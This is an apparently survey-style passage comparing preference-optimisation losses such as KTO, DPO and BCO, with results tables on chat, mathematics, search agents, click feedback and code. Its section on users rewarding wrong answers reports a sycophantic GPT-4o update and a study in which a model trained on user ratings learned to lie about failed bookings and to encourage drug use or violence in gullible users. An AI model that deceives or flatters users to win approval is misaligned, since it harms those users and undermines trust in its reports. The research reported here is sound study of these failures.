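In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that many claims that one method beats another came from uneven tuning. They compared four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones. The pairwise losses were DPO, ORPO, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' log-ratios, and SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token. The pointwise losses were APO-zero, NCA, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) and Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO adds two terms to DPO's loss that pull each answer's log-ratio towards its own fixed target.

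All models went through SFT first. For most methods, the researchers then tried four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and at least six values of β, and kept the best combination. The project took about 651 GPU-days. Tuning mattered a great deal. Adding an adjustable β to ASFT and tuning it raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and its AlpacaEval score on Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points.

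The table gives each method's best result. The summaries column is the win rate against reference summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. The chat columns are length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, and the mathematics columns are average accuracies on six tests with known answers.

| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
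| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
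| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods score within noise of one another, and a pointwise method scores highest. The 3B chat scores are nearly as close. On the 8B model, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one by at least 3.5 points, with standard errors of about 0.8. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and with the larger Qwen model on mathematics. A judge's preference for long or polished answers cannot explain the mathematics result, because no judge was involved.

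The lead at 14B comes from the harder tests. On GSM8K, where KTO once had its largest advantage over DPO, the scores were within 0.4 points of each other, with Cal-DPO at 87.6%, DPO at 87.3% and APO-zero at 87.2%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DPO scored 54.7% and APO-zero 50.5%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test on the Llama chat results to check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" made no difference, all 70 ways of dividing the eight scores into two groups of four would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those 70 divisions in which the first group leads the second by at least as much as the pairwise group actually leads the pointwise group.

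| Measure | Pairwise lead, Llama 3B | p | Pairwise lead, Llama 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

When the pairwise methods hold the top four places, the real division produces the largest lead of all 70, and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. The size of the lead does not then change the p-value, so leads of 1.51 on the small model and 7.36 on the larger model both get 0.014. The test shows that the order is unlikely to be an accident of labelling. It does not account for how the scores might change if the researchers trained the models again. The four measures are also not independent evidence, because all four were taken on the same eight models.

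Two further checks support this result. The first compares methods by the average of their three best settings instead of their single best. On the 8B model, the weakest pairwise average is 25.7 and the strongest pointwise average is 22.8, so the order did not depend on one lucky setting. The second check keeps the score the same and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) both use log-odds, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points at 8B. On the 14B Qwen model, the pairwise version also won with two other scores taken from recent papers, by 2.4 and 0.9 points.

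APO-zero did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid in all the Llama and Mistral experiments, so an even lower rate might have helped it. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate in the grid, so they might also have improved with a higher one.

KTO was not among the eight methods compared. It estimates its reference point, whereas all four pointwise methods in the comparison use fixed reference points or fixed targets. The closest of these to KTO is APO-zero, which on pairs is the same loss as KTO with $z_0$ set to 0 and equal weights. APO-zero's results therefore apply to KTO when the estimate falls to zero and stays there, as it did in the BCO experiments. They are weaker evidence about KTO with a nonzero estimate, or about BCO, a pointwise method that mostly matched DPO in the BCO paper's own tests.

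### Nearly the same experiment with opposite results

Ethayarajh and colleagues' Zephyr experiment and Gorbatovski and colleagues' Mistral experiment used the same base model, SFT dataset and preference dataset. Both also tested the same pointwise loss, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call "KTO without $z_0$" and Gorbatovski and colleagues call APO-zero. This loss beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on BBH in the Zephyr experiment, but lost to DPO on every chat benchmark in the Mistral experiment.

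The researchers measured different things. The first paper's scores come from reasoning problems with definite answers, and the second's come from judges who compared chat answers. A loss could plausibly improve one kind of score and lower the other. The training settings also differed. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO with β at 0.1, whereas its best value in the later Mistral experiment was 0.005, and the later work used batches four times larger.

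The Qwen results make it unlikely that DPO is inherently bad at school mathematics. Tuned DPO, trained on mathematical solutions, raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 66.8% to 83.0%, while APO-zero reached 80.7%. However, the Zephyr experiment used UltraFeedback, a general dataset, so the Qwen experiment does not repeat it. The missing measurement is the GSM8K score of a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback with tuned DPO, which would take little compute to obtain.

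### When the test differs from the training data

Users also ask about things that the preference data did not cover. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models in one domain and tested them in another. They compared DPO, KTO and ORPO with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, using base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

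One task was summarisation. The preference data came from Reddit posts, and the second test used news articles. These are Llama's win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-5-nano as judge:

| Training before preference tuning | DPO, Reddit | KTO, Reddit | DPO, news | KTO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 79.0 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 89.9 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 87.7 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
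| SFT on news | 67.8 | 65.1 | 56.8 | 56.4 |

DPO did better than KTO on Reddit in every row. On news, it had a clear lead in two rows, and the methods were close in the others. DPO's gap between Reddit and news was larger than KTO's in every row, but only because DPO did so well on Reddit.

For the second task, the models learned from questions to engineers and then answered questions about cooking. The higher-scoring method depended on the SFT data, so these results give no reason to prefer either one. After SFT on engineering questions, DPO scored 61.5% and KTO 59.0%. After SFT on both subjects, KTO scored 66.3% and DPO 58.8%. After SFT on cooking alone, DPO scored 64.7% and KTO 58.3%.

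KTO did best on safety. The training data covered cybercrime and the test covered violence. The score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag. Without SFT, OLMo scored 76.5% with KTO and 58.1% with DPO. After SFT on both domains, KTO and DPO each scored about 65%. On Llama, KTO scored 70.5% without SFT but only 35.5% after SFT on the cybercrime data, a far bigger change than most differences between methods. The filter also passes useless answers, so a high score does not prove that a model refused sensibly.

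Karouzos and colleagues also adapted the models with synthetic data. They had a larger model answer prompts from the new domain, then treated its answers as preferred and the dataset's original answers as rejected. On Llama, KTO won 83.0% of the news comparisons and DPO won 78.5%. Neither did better than plain SFT on the same synthetic answers, which won 83.4%.

SFT on the synthetic answers brought OLMo's safety score for violence to 95.6%. DPO on the synthetic pairs then lowered it to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO both kept it above 95%. DPO's loss does not constrain the overall level of probability, which could explain the drop, but the researchers did not measure where the lost probability went.

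High win rates also came with less varied summaries. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus their average similarity. This diversity score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on top of it, but only 0.07 or 0.08 for all the offline methods, including KTO, with the synthetic data. About 10% of the synthetic-data summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. The judge did not detect this repetition because each summary was fine when read on its own.

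### Search agents

The most recent evidence comes from *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which describes two agents that search the web over dozens of steps. They have 9 and 27 billion parameters and are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The team trained them with SFT, then KTO, then reinforcement learning. To choose the method for the second stage, the team also trained a DPO version from the same pool of search records.

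Each record covers a search from the question to the final answer. A search was desirable if the evidence supported its answer. It was undesirable if it ended in a wrong or empty answer, ran out of time, misused its tools, settled too early on a plausible candidate, or continued after it had enough evidence. The test used 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

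| | 9B accuracy | 27B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 57.0% | 66.5% |

KTO improved both models and DPO made both worse. Out of 200 questions, KTO beat DPO by 15 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger. Because the KTO and DPO versions of each model answered the same questions, the 15-question difference is significant at the 5% level only if one version was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 60 of them. Chen and colleagues do not claim significance.

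They also say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 16 and a β of 0.1, but KTO trained on 10,672 separate searches and DPO on 7,080 pairs. Exactly half of KTO's searches were desirable and the rest undesirable, while each DPO pair matched a good search with a typical failure. The two datasets may therefore differ in which searches they contain and how often each appears.

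After KTO, the 9B model completed fewer searches (79.0%, down from 87.5%), and timeouts doubled to 20.0%. The slowest tenth of its searches took at least 178 rounds, up from 113. The researchers attribute this to a habit of self-checking. Accuracy still rose, so the searches that finished must have been right more often. The later reinforcement learning stage removed nearly all the timeouts.

### Two small comparisons that favour DPO

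Vo, Nguyen and Ha (2026), in *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts*, trained a model to translate photographs of old Vietnamese manuscripts written in a script based on Chinese characters. Its language model had only about 60 million parameters. PPO, DPO and KTO all started from the same SFT model and made one pass through 2,362 examples. DPO beat KTO on every measure of quality, but usually by very little. On BLEU-4, which counts exact matches of four-word sequences with a reference translation, DPO scored 0.654, KTO 0.646 and the SFT model 0.509. The largest gap between DPO and KTO was 0.025, on a measure of similarity in meaning. Vo and colleagues describe these margins as trends.

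*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used DPO and KTO as baselines for two new methods. The experiments trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets, with 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing. KTO was less accurate than DPO in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average accuracy of 57% against 61%.

This is poor evidence about KTO. With 100 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. On UltraFeedback, both methods scored 50% or less, no better than guessing. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. DPO trains for this directly, and a model that scores higher on it doesn't necessarily write better answers.

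### What could reconcile these results?

Only two of the possible explanations, earlier SFT and the amount of training, have had anything like a direct test.

The evidence for SFT is stronger. KTO's clearest wins over DPO on the Llama models and on OLMo's safety test came without SFT, and both leads disappeared when SFT came first. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT from 1% to 100% of UltraChat and found that pairwise methods were generally ahead once a model had seen more than 5% of it. At 3%, ASFT, a pointwise method, beat two of the four pairwise methods. KTO therefore seems most likely to beat DPO when a model has had little or no SFT. The Zephyr and Bathys models are exceptions, since KTO beat DPO on both after a full SFT stage.

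A set of 1,000 pairs becomes 2,000 examples for KTO, so with the same batch size KTO makes twice as many updates as DPO in one pass. To control for this, one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' ablations trained KTO on only one answer from each UltraFeedback pair, which gave it as many examples as DPO had pairs. It scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BBH, still well above DPO's 40.0 and 44.1. Extra updates might explain a few points of KTO's lead on Zephyr, but not most of it. The Bathys comparison has no similar check. If both methods made two passes there, KTO would have made about 1,330 updates and DPO about 890.

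The amount of data seems to matter less. When Karouzos and colleagues cut the synthetic summaries by 90%, KTO's win rate on news rose by 1.4 points and DPO's fell by 1.4.

A low learning rate cannot fully explain KTO's losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate for KTO that is several times DPO's, but at DPO's usual rate KTO won in their own experiments and in Bathys, and lost in the BCO experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for APO-zero don't support a simple rule either. Its best rate was less than a third of DPO's on Llama 8B but twice DPO's on Qwen 7B.

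β may be more important. APO-zero's best β on Llama 8B was 0.003, far below KTO's usual 0.1. At that setting, an answer must be almost 600 nats from the reference point before its weight halves, so the S-shaped curve is close to a straight line for most answers. If KTO has a similar optimum, most published comparisons have run it with too large a β. None of the experiments in this section tuned both KTO and DPO over a full grid, so the question is open.

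Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise. They predict that DPO will do better when preferences are clean and consistent, and that KTO will do better when they are noisy or contradictory, because KTO learns little from examples that the policy has badly wrong. The manuscript result fits, since Vo and colleagues made the rejected translations by deliberately damaging good ones. The Bathys result fits less well, because its labels depend largely on whether the answer was right. The UltraFeedback results are the hardest to explain this way, because the dataset's noise is the same for everyone who uses it, yet KTO beat DPO in one paper and generally lost to it in another. None of these experiments included the direct test, which would be to flip a known share of the labels and see whether the order of the methods changes.

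If model capacity explains the results, it must involve more than size. Pythia and Llama models overlap in size at about 7 and 12 billion parameters, but only Llama showed a difference between KTO and DPO. Where size did matter, the same method did not always lead. A gap in favour of pairwise losses appeared when model size increased from 3 to 8 billion parameters, which Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute to pointwise losses partly fitting each prompt's average reward. In Bathys, KTO led, but its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 3 as the model tripled in size.

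Judge bias and answer length explain some of the chat results. On Llama 8B, pairwise losses led KTO on AlpacaEval by 7.4 points before the correction for length and 5.1 after it, so length accounts for about a third of the lead. KTO does not always keep answers short, though, and its answers doubled in length in the Pythia test of Proximalized Preference Optimization. Biased judges can't be the main cause of the mixed results, because results also conflict on tests with definite answers. KTO won on GSM8K and BrowseComp, and pairwise losses won on mathematics with the 14B Qwen model.

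Finally, small changes to KTO mean that some of these experiments test a different reference point from the one Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed. Liu and colleagues set the reference point to the average log-ratio of the preferred answers, so a typical preferred answer counts as neither a gain nor a loss, however much the policy has improved. Their formula also averages that log-ratio per token, while the reward covers the whole answer, which puts the reference point and the reward on different scales. Vo and colleagues estimated the reference point within each batch, but their batches held a single example, and the original method needs at least two.

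## What can be learned from feedback that does not come in pairs?

Comparisons of KTO and DPO mostly use preference pairs, but KTO can also learn from feedback on single answers, which many services already collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from a live product, votes on a forum, and star ratings, with four or five stars counted as good and one or two as bad. Software can also supply labels by running a program's tests or checking an answer against a known solution. For agents, one label can cover a whole run, as in the Bathys search experiments.

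### What a binary label leaves out

Ethayarajh and colleagues call their way of splitting preference pairs naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better. Splitting preserves the order of the two answers, but it labels the preferred one good and the other bad regardless of their actual quality. An answer that deserves 8 out of 10 is labeled bad if it was paired with a 9, and an answer that deserves 2 is labeled good if it was paired with a 1.

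Using a threshold to turn ratings into good or bad labels has the opposite fault, since it keeps a rough level but loses the order of answers on the same side. Suppose four answers to one prompt have 5, 4, 3 and 1 stars. If 4 stars or more counts as good, the labels preserve four of the six comparisons implied by the ratings, but no longer show that 5 beats 4 or that 3 beats 1. If only 5 stars counts as good, the labels preserve three, and the 4-star answer gets the same label as the 1-star answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme ratings more weight. Training would then reinforce the 5-star answer more strongly than the 4-star one, but a 3-star answer just below the threshold would still count as bad.

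Splitting pairs into separate good and bad labels can lose less information than it seems to when each answer appears in several pairs. If people rank three answers A, B and C, in that order, the three pairs label A good twice, C bad twice, and B good once and bad once. KTO's curve is equally steep in both directions, so with equal weights the two updates to B cancel, whatever its reward. Training raises A's reward, lowers C's and leaves B's between them.

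### KTO without the partner answers

In most of the original experiments, every good answer had a bad counterpart in the data. To test whether KTO depended on this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B after randomly discarding more and more of the good answers. With 90% of them gone, there were ten bad answers for every good one. They set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and left $\lambda_U$ at 1, which gives the good answers 4/3 the total weight of the bad ones, within KTO's recommended range. The model still did better than one trained with DPO.

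The training set shrank by only 45% because all the bad answers stayed. With the heavy weight on good answers, an answer wrongly labeled good now counts 13 times as much. A random batch of 32 would contain about three good answers on average, and about one batch in twenty would contain none. DPO is also a fairly weak baseline on this model, at least without SFT, where KTO significantly outperformed it using all the data.

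The researchers also repeated their OpenAssistant experiment with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. In this dataset, people wrote the answers to a prompt independently of one another. These are the win rates against the dataset's own answers, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Win rate (%, with 90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before preference training | 52.5 ± 3.7 |
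| with DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 |
| with KTO, all answers | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| with KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned version | 62.1 ± 3.1 |

With one answer per prompt, KTO scores 3.1 points higher than DPO. That is about one standard error, so the result is better evidence that the two methods perform equally well than that KTO is better. Equal performance would still be useful if single answers are much cheaper to collect than pairs.

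Both experiments show that KTO can learn when the partner answer is missing. They are weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, because the labels came from datasets of preferences or rankings. An answer was "good" because somebody had placed it above another answer to the same prompt. Random deletion also leaves the good and bad answers with about the same mix of topics, which is not guaranteed in a live service.

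### When good and bad marks come from different prompts

The first version of the BCO paper, from 2024, describes a model that writes well and codes badly. It gets thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts. Training can then lower a pointwise loss by making typical prose more probable and typical code less probable, even if the policy doesn't learn which prose or code is good. DPO can't reduce its loss this way, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt.

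Jung and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how much each bad answer counts. Let $p^+(x)$ and $p^-(x)$ be the frequency of a prompt among the good and the bad marks. With BCO's reference point $\delta$, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[w(x)\,\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}$$

The ratio $w(x)$ makes the bad marks count as if they had come from the same mix of prompts as the good ones:

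| Prompts | Share of good marks | Share of bad marks | Weight of each bad mark | Share of bad marks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Coding | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |

These frequencies are unknown for individual prompts, so the method trains a small classifier to estimate the probability of a good mark from the prompt alone. If the estimate for a writing prompt is 80%, the weight is the odds, 0.8/0.2, or 4. Jung and colleagues used a frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters and averaged eight simple classifiers on top of it. These odds equal the density ratio only if there are as many good marks as bad ones. With three times as many bad marks, every weight would be a third of the correct size unless the developer adjusted for the imbalance.

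Reweighting has two further drawbacks. Because the weights are uneven, 100 bad marks with the weights in the table provide only about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones, by the usual rule of thumb. The method also cuts the weight of complaints about coding to a quarter, although this model most needs to improve at coding.

To test reweighting, Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the responses marked good came from ShareGPT conversations and those marked bad came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, except that a share of prompts had both good and bad responses. When that share was 25%, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the SFT model on the FLAN tasks, while reweighted BCO did better than the SFT model.

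Another experiment imitated a deployed service. It used only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Good marks were much rarer for FLAN and question-answering prompts than for conversations. These are the trained model's win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers:

| | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
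|---|---|---|
| Reference point 0 | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| BCO's midpoint | 13.8% | 16.2% |

Reweighting and the midpoint each helped, and using both gave roughly the sum of their gains. BCO with reweighting also beat BCO without it on Mistral 7B and on similar datasets built from two Llama 2 models' answers. KTO did not improve StableLM on the two Llama datasets, though it was run at a fifth of its recommended starting learning rate.

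One ablation casts doubt on the explanation. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting bad answers by the classifier's uncertainty, measured as entropy, which also beat unweighted BCO. In the writing and coding example, the entropy is 0.50 for both kinds of prompt, so this rule would halve the influence of every bad mark without changing the mix of topics. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving bad marks less influence and not from matching prompts. Weighting the good answers by the inverse ratio instead gave the best result on one dataset but did worse than no weighting on another.

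### Clicks in a live product

Real users usually give no explicit rating, so developers have to infer one from their behaviour. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Xiaobu, OPPO's phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. After each reply, a language model suggests a few follow-up requests, such as "Clear device cache". The team labelled the whole set a good example if the user clicked any of the suggestions, and a bad one otherwise. They ruled out DPO because the logs almost never contain two sets of suggestions for the same conversation.

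A missing click is weak evidence of a bad suggestion, particularly from someone who rarely clicks. ToolRec therefore changes the weight in KTO's loss from example to example. With $u$ for a user's own click rate, it is

$$w_u = 1 \mp 0.25\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{u-0.07}{s}\Big)$$

with a minus sign for good examples and a plus sign for bad ones, where $s$ measures the spread of click rates. A click from an infrequent clicker counts for more, and so does a missing click from a frequent one. A second weight, of up to 2.25, favours clicked suggestions that start a function on the phone. Suggestions of this kind that nobody clicked have a weight of zero, so the model never learns from a phone function that users ignored. This rule reflects what OPPO wants the assistant to do as well as what users chose.

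In April 2026 the team gave each of four versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 5% of the traffic for a week:

| | Clicks | Click-through rate | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| SFT | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec (weighted KTO) | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

Ordinary KTO accounts for about 70% of the rise in click-through rate, and SFT for almost none of it. Each rate is based on more than three million suggestions, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A model judged relevance on only 1,000 samples per version, so each fall in relevance is within two standard errors, but all three trained models fell by a similar amount. Clicks measure what attracts users, which can differ from what fits the conversation.

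This test took place in a commercial product and used naturally unpaired data, which the original KTO experiments did not. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their KTO-trained models for research and published them on Hugging Face.

### Labels for parts of an answer

A single label for a long answer doesn't identify which parts are wrong. If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, it fails its tests, and KTO makes all four functions less probable. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, label the functions separately. Their method, Step-KTOder, starts with a correct solution and has a strong coding model rewrite it as several functions, then write tests for each. The model being trained fills in the function bodies eight times. To label one of its functions, the researchers insert it into the correct solution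 and run that function's tests, so mistakes in the model's other functions can't affect the result.

The loss adds a KTO term for each function to the usual term for the program:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{program}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\lambda_i - v_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of functions. The value $v_i$ depends on the log-ratio of function $i$'s tokens alone, measured against a separate reference point. The sum excludes functions without valid tests.

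This loss can make correct functions less likely, although the paper describes it as preserving them and penalising only the faulty one. Suppose a failing program has three functions, one of them faulty, β is the same in both terms, and training has just begun. The program term pushes every function down with a weight of β/4. The function term pushes each correct function up with only a third of that weight, because it is divided by $n$. Correct functions therefore lose probability at half the rate of the faulty one. This effect can weaken later in training, since the reward for a whole program tends to reach the flat part of KTO's curve sooner than the reward for one function.

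The researchers trained three models that already followed coding instructions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Before | DPO | KTO | Step-KTOder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
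| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

Nechnech and colleagues report relative gains of up to 11.5% over KTO. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the gains there amount to one or two more solved tasks per model. The direction of the difference was the same with three random seeds, so a small real improvement is plausible.

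The evidence for the labels themselves is much stronger. When the researchers replaced the functions labelled bad in failing programs with correct ones, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was a poor substitute for running the tests. Its labels matched the test results on 94.1% of the faulty functions but only 52.2% of the correct ones, and training on them gave worse results.

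Reasoning has no functions to test, but it does have steps. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. They marked the reasoning good if the model was right only with it, and bad if the model was right only without it. This produced 4,830 good and 2,143 bad examples. Other models then sorted each segment of reasoning into one of 15 types, such as recalling a fact or checking a result. In KTO's reward, each segment's log-ratio gets a weight:

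$$w = \frac{\text{probability of this change of type in runs with the same label}}{\text{probability of this change of type in all runs}}$$

If good runs move from recalling to checking 30% of the time and all runs do so 20% of the time, that step has a weight of 1.5 in a good run.

On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, ordinary KTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 34.1% to 35.5%, and the weighted version raised it to 37.3%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary KTO lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 29.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 31.0%. Ordinary KTO may have helped only the 8B model because the examples came from that model.

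### Labels for one user

In work on personalisation, Ma and colleagues used other people's texts as bad examples, although nobody had judged those texts to be bad. Training on these labels teaches the model to avoid even what the target user shares with other people, such as correct grammar or the usual form of a headline.

The correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which only some of the positive cases have labels. Suppose a share α of the other people's writing is really acceptable to the user. The average loss from calling all of it bad then mixes a mistaken part, with weight α, and a justified part, with weight 1 − α. The user's own texts give an estimate of the mistaken part, so the method can subtract it. Write $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for BCO's losses when a text counts as good or bad:

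$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^-]\Big)$$

This subtraction pushes the user's own texts up harder. When α is 0.3, with the user's texts 1 above the reference point and the others' 0.5 below it, the upward push rises from 0.27 to 0.58 and the downward push from 0.38 to 0.54. Once the user's texts reach about 1.4 above the reference point, the bracket falls to zero and the others' texts stop affecting the policy. This prevents the subtracted term from lowering the loss indefinitely.

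The researchers estimate α from how similar the users' past texts are. They tested the method, C-BPO, with Mistral 7B on five writing tasks. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user really wrote:

| Task | SFT on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO | DPO with generated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 | 0.392 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 | 0.335 |
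| Topic writing | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.281 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 | 0.205 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 | 0.519 |

KTO and BCO scored below SFT on every task, but the correction made the other people's texts useful. KTO and BCO also got worse when the researchers chose other users who wrote like the target user, as one would expect if shared preferences are the problem. The method needs access to many people's raw texts, which may rule it out where privacy matters.

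### When users reward the wrong answers

Better weights can't help if users approve of answers that are bad for them. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

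OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

This case is evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, whichever loss uses them, but it was not a test of KTO. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, does not mention KTO, and changed several things at once.

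In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then repeated the process with each new model. Within a few rounds, the model learned to please users in harmful ways. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that.

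In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with the rest. KTO's tendency to side with the majority does not prevent this, because it applies when people disagree about the same prompt. These users' prompts differed from the others', so the model could treat them differently.

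Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the feedback, not to KTO. In preliminary experiments, a variant of expert iteration gave similar results. They did not measure whether KTO is more or less prone to the behaviour than DPO. The users were language models, some instructed to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows the effect of training on feedback from such users, but not how common such users are.

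Two remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead.

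## Does human psychology explain why these losses work?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO, DPO and PPO all succeed partly because their losses reflect human biases in decision-making. They call such losses human-aware losses, or HALOs, by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limits of their machines.

### What makes a loss human-aware

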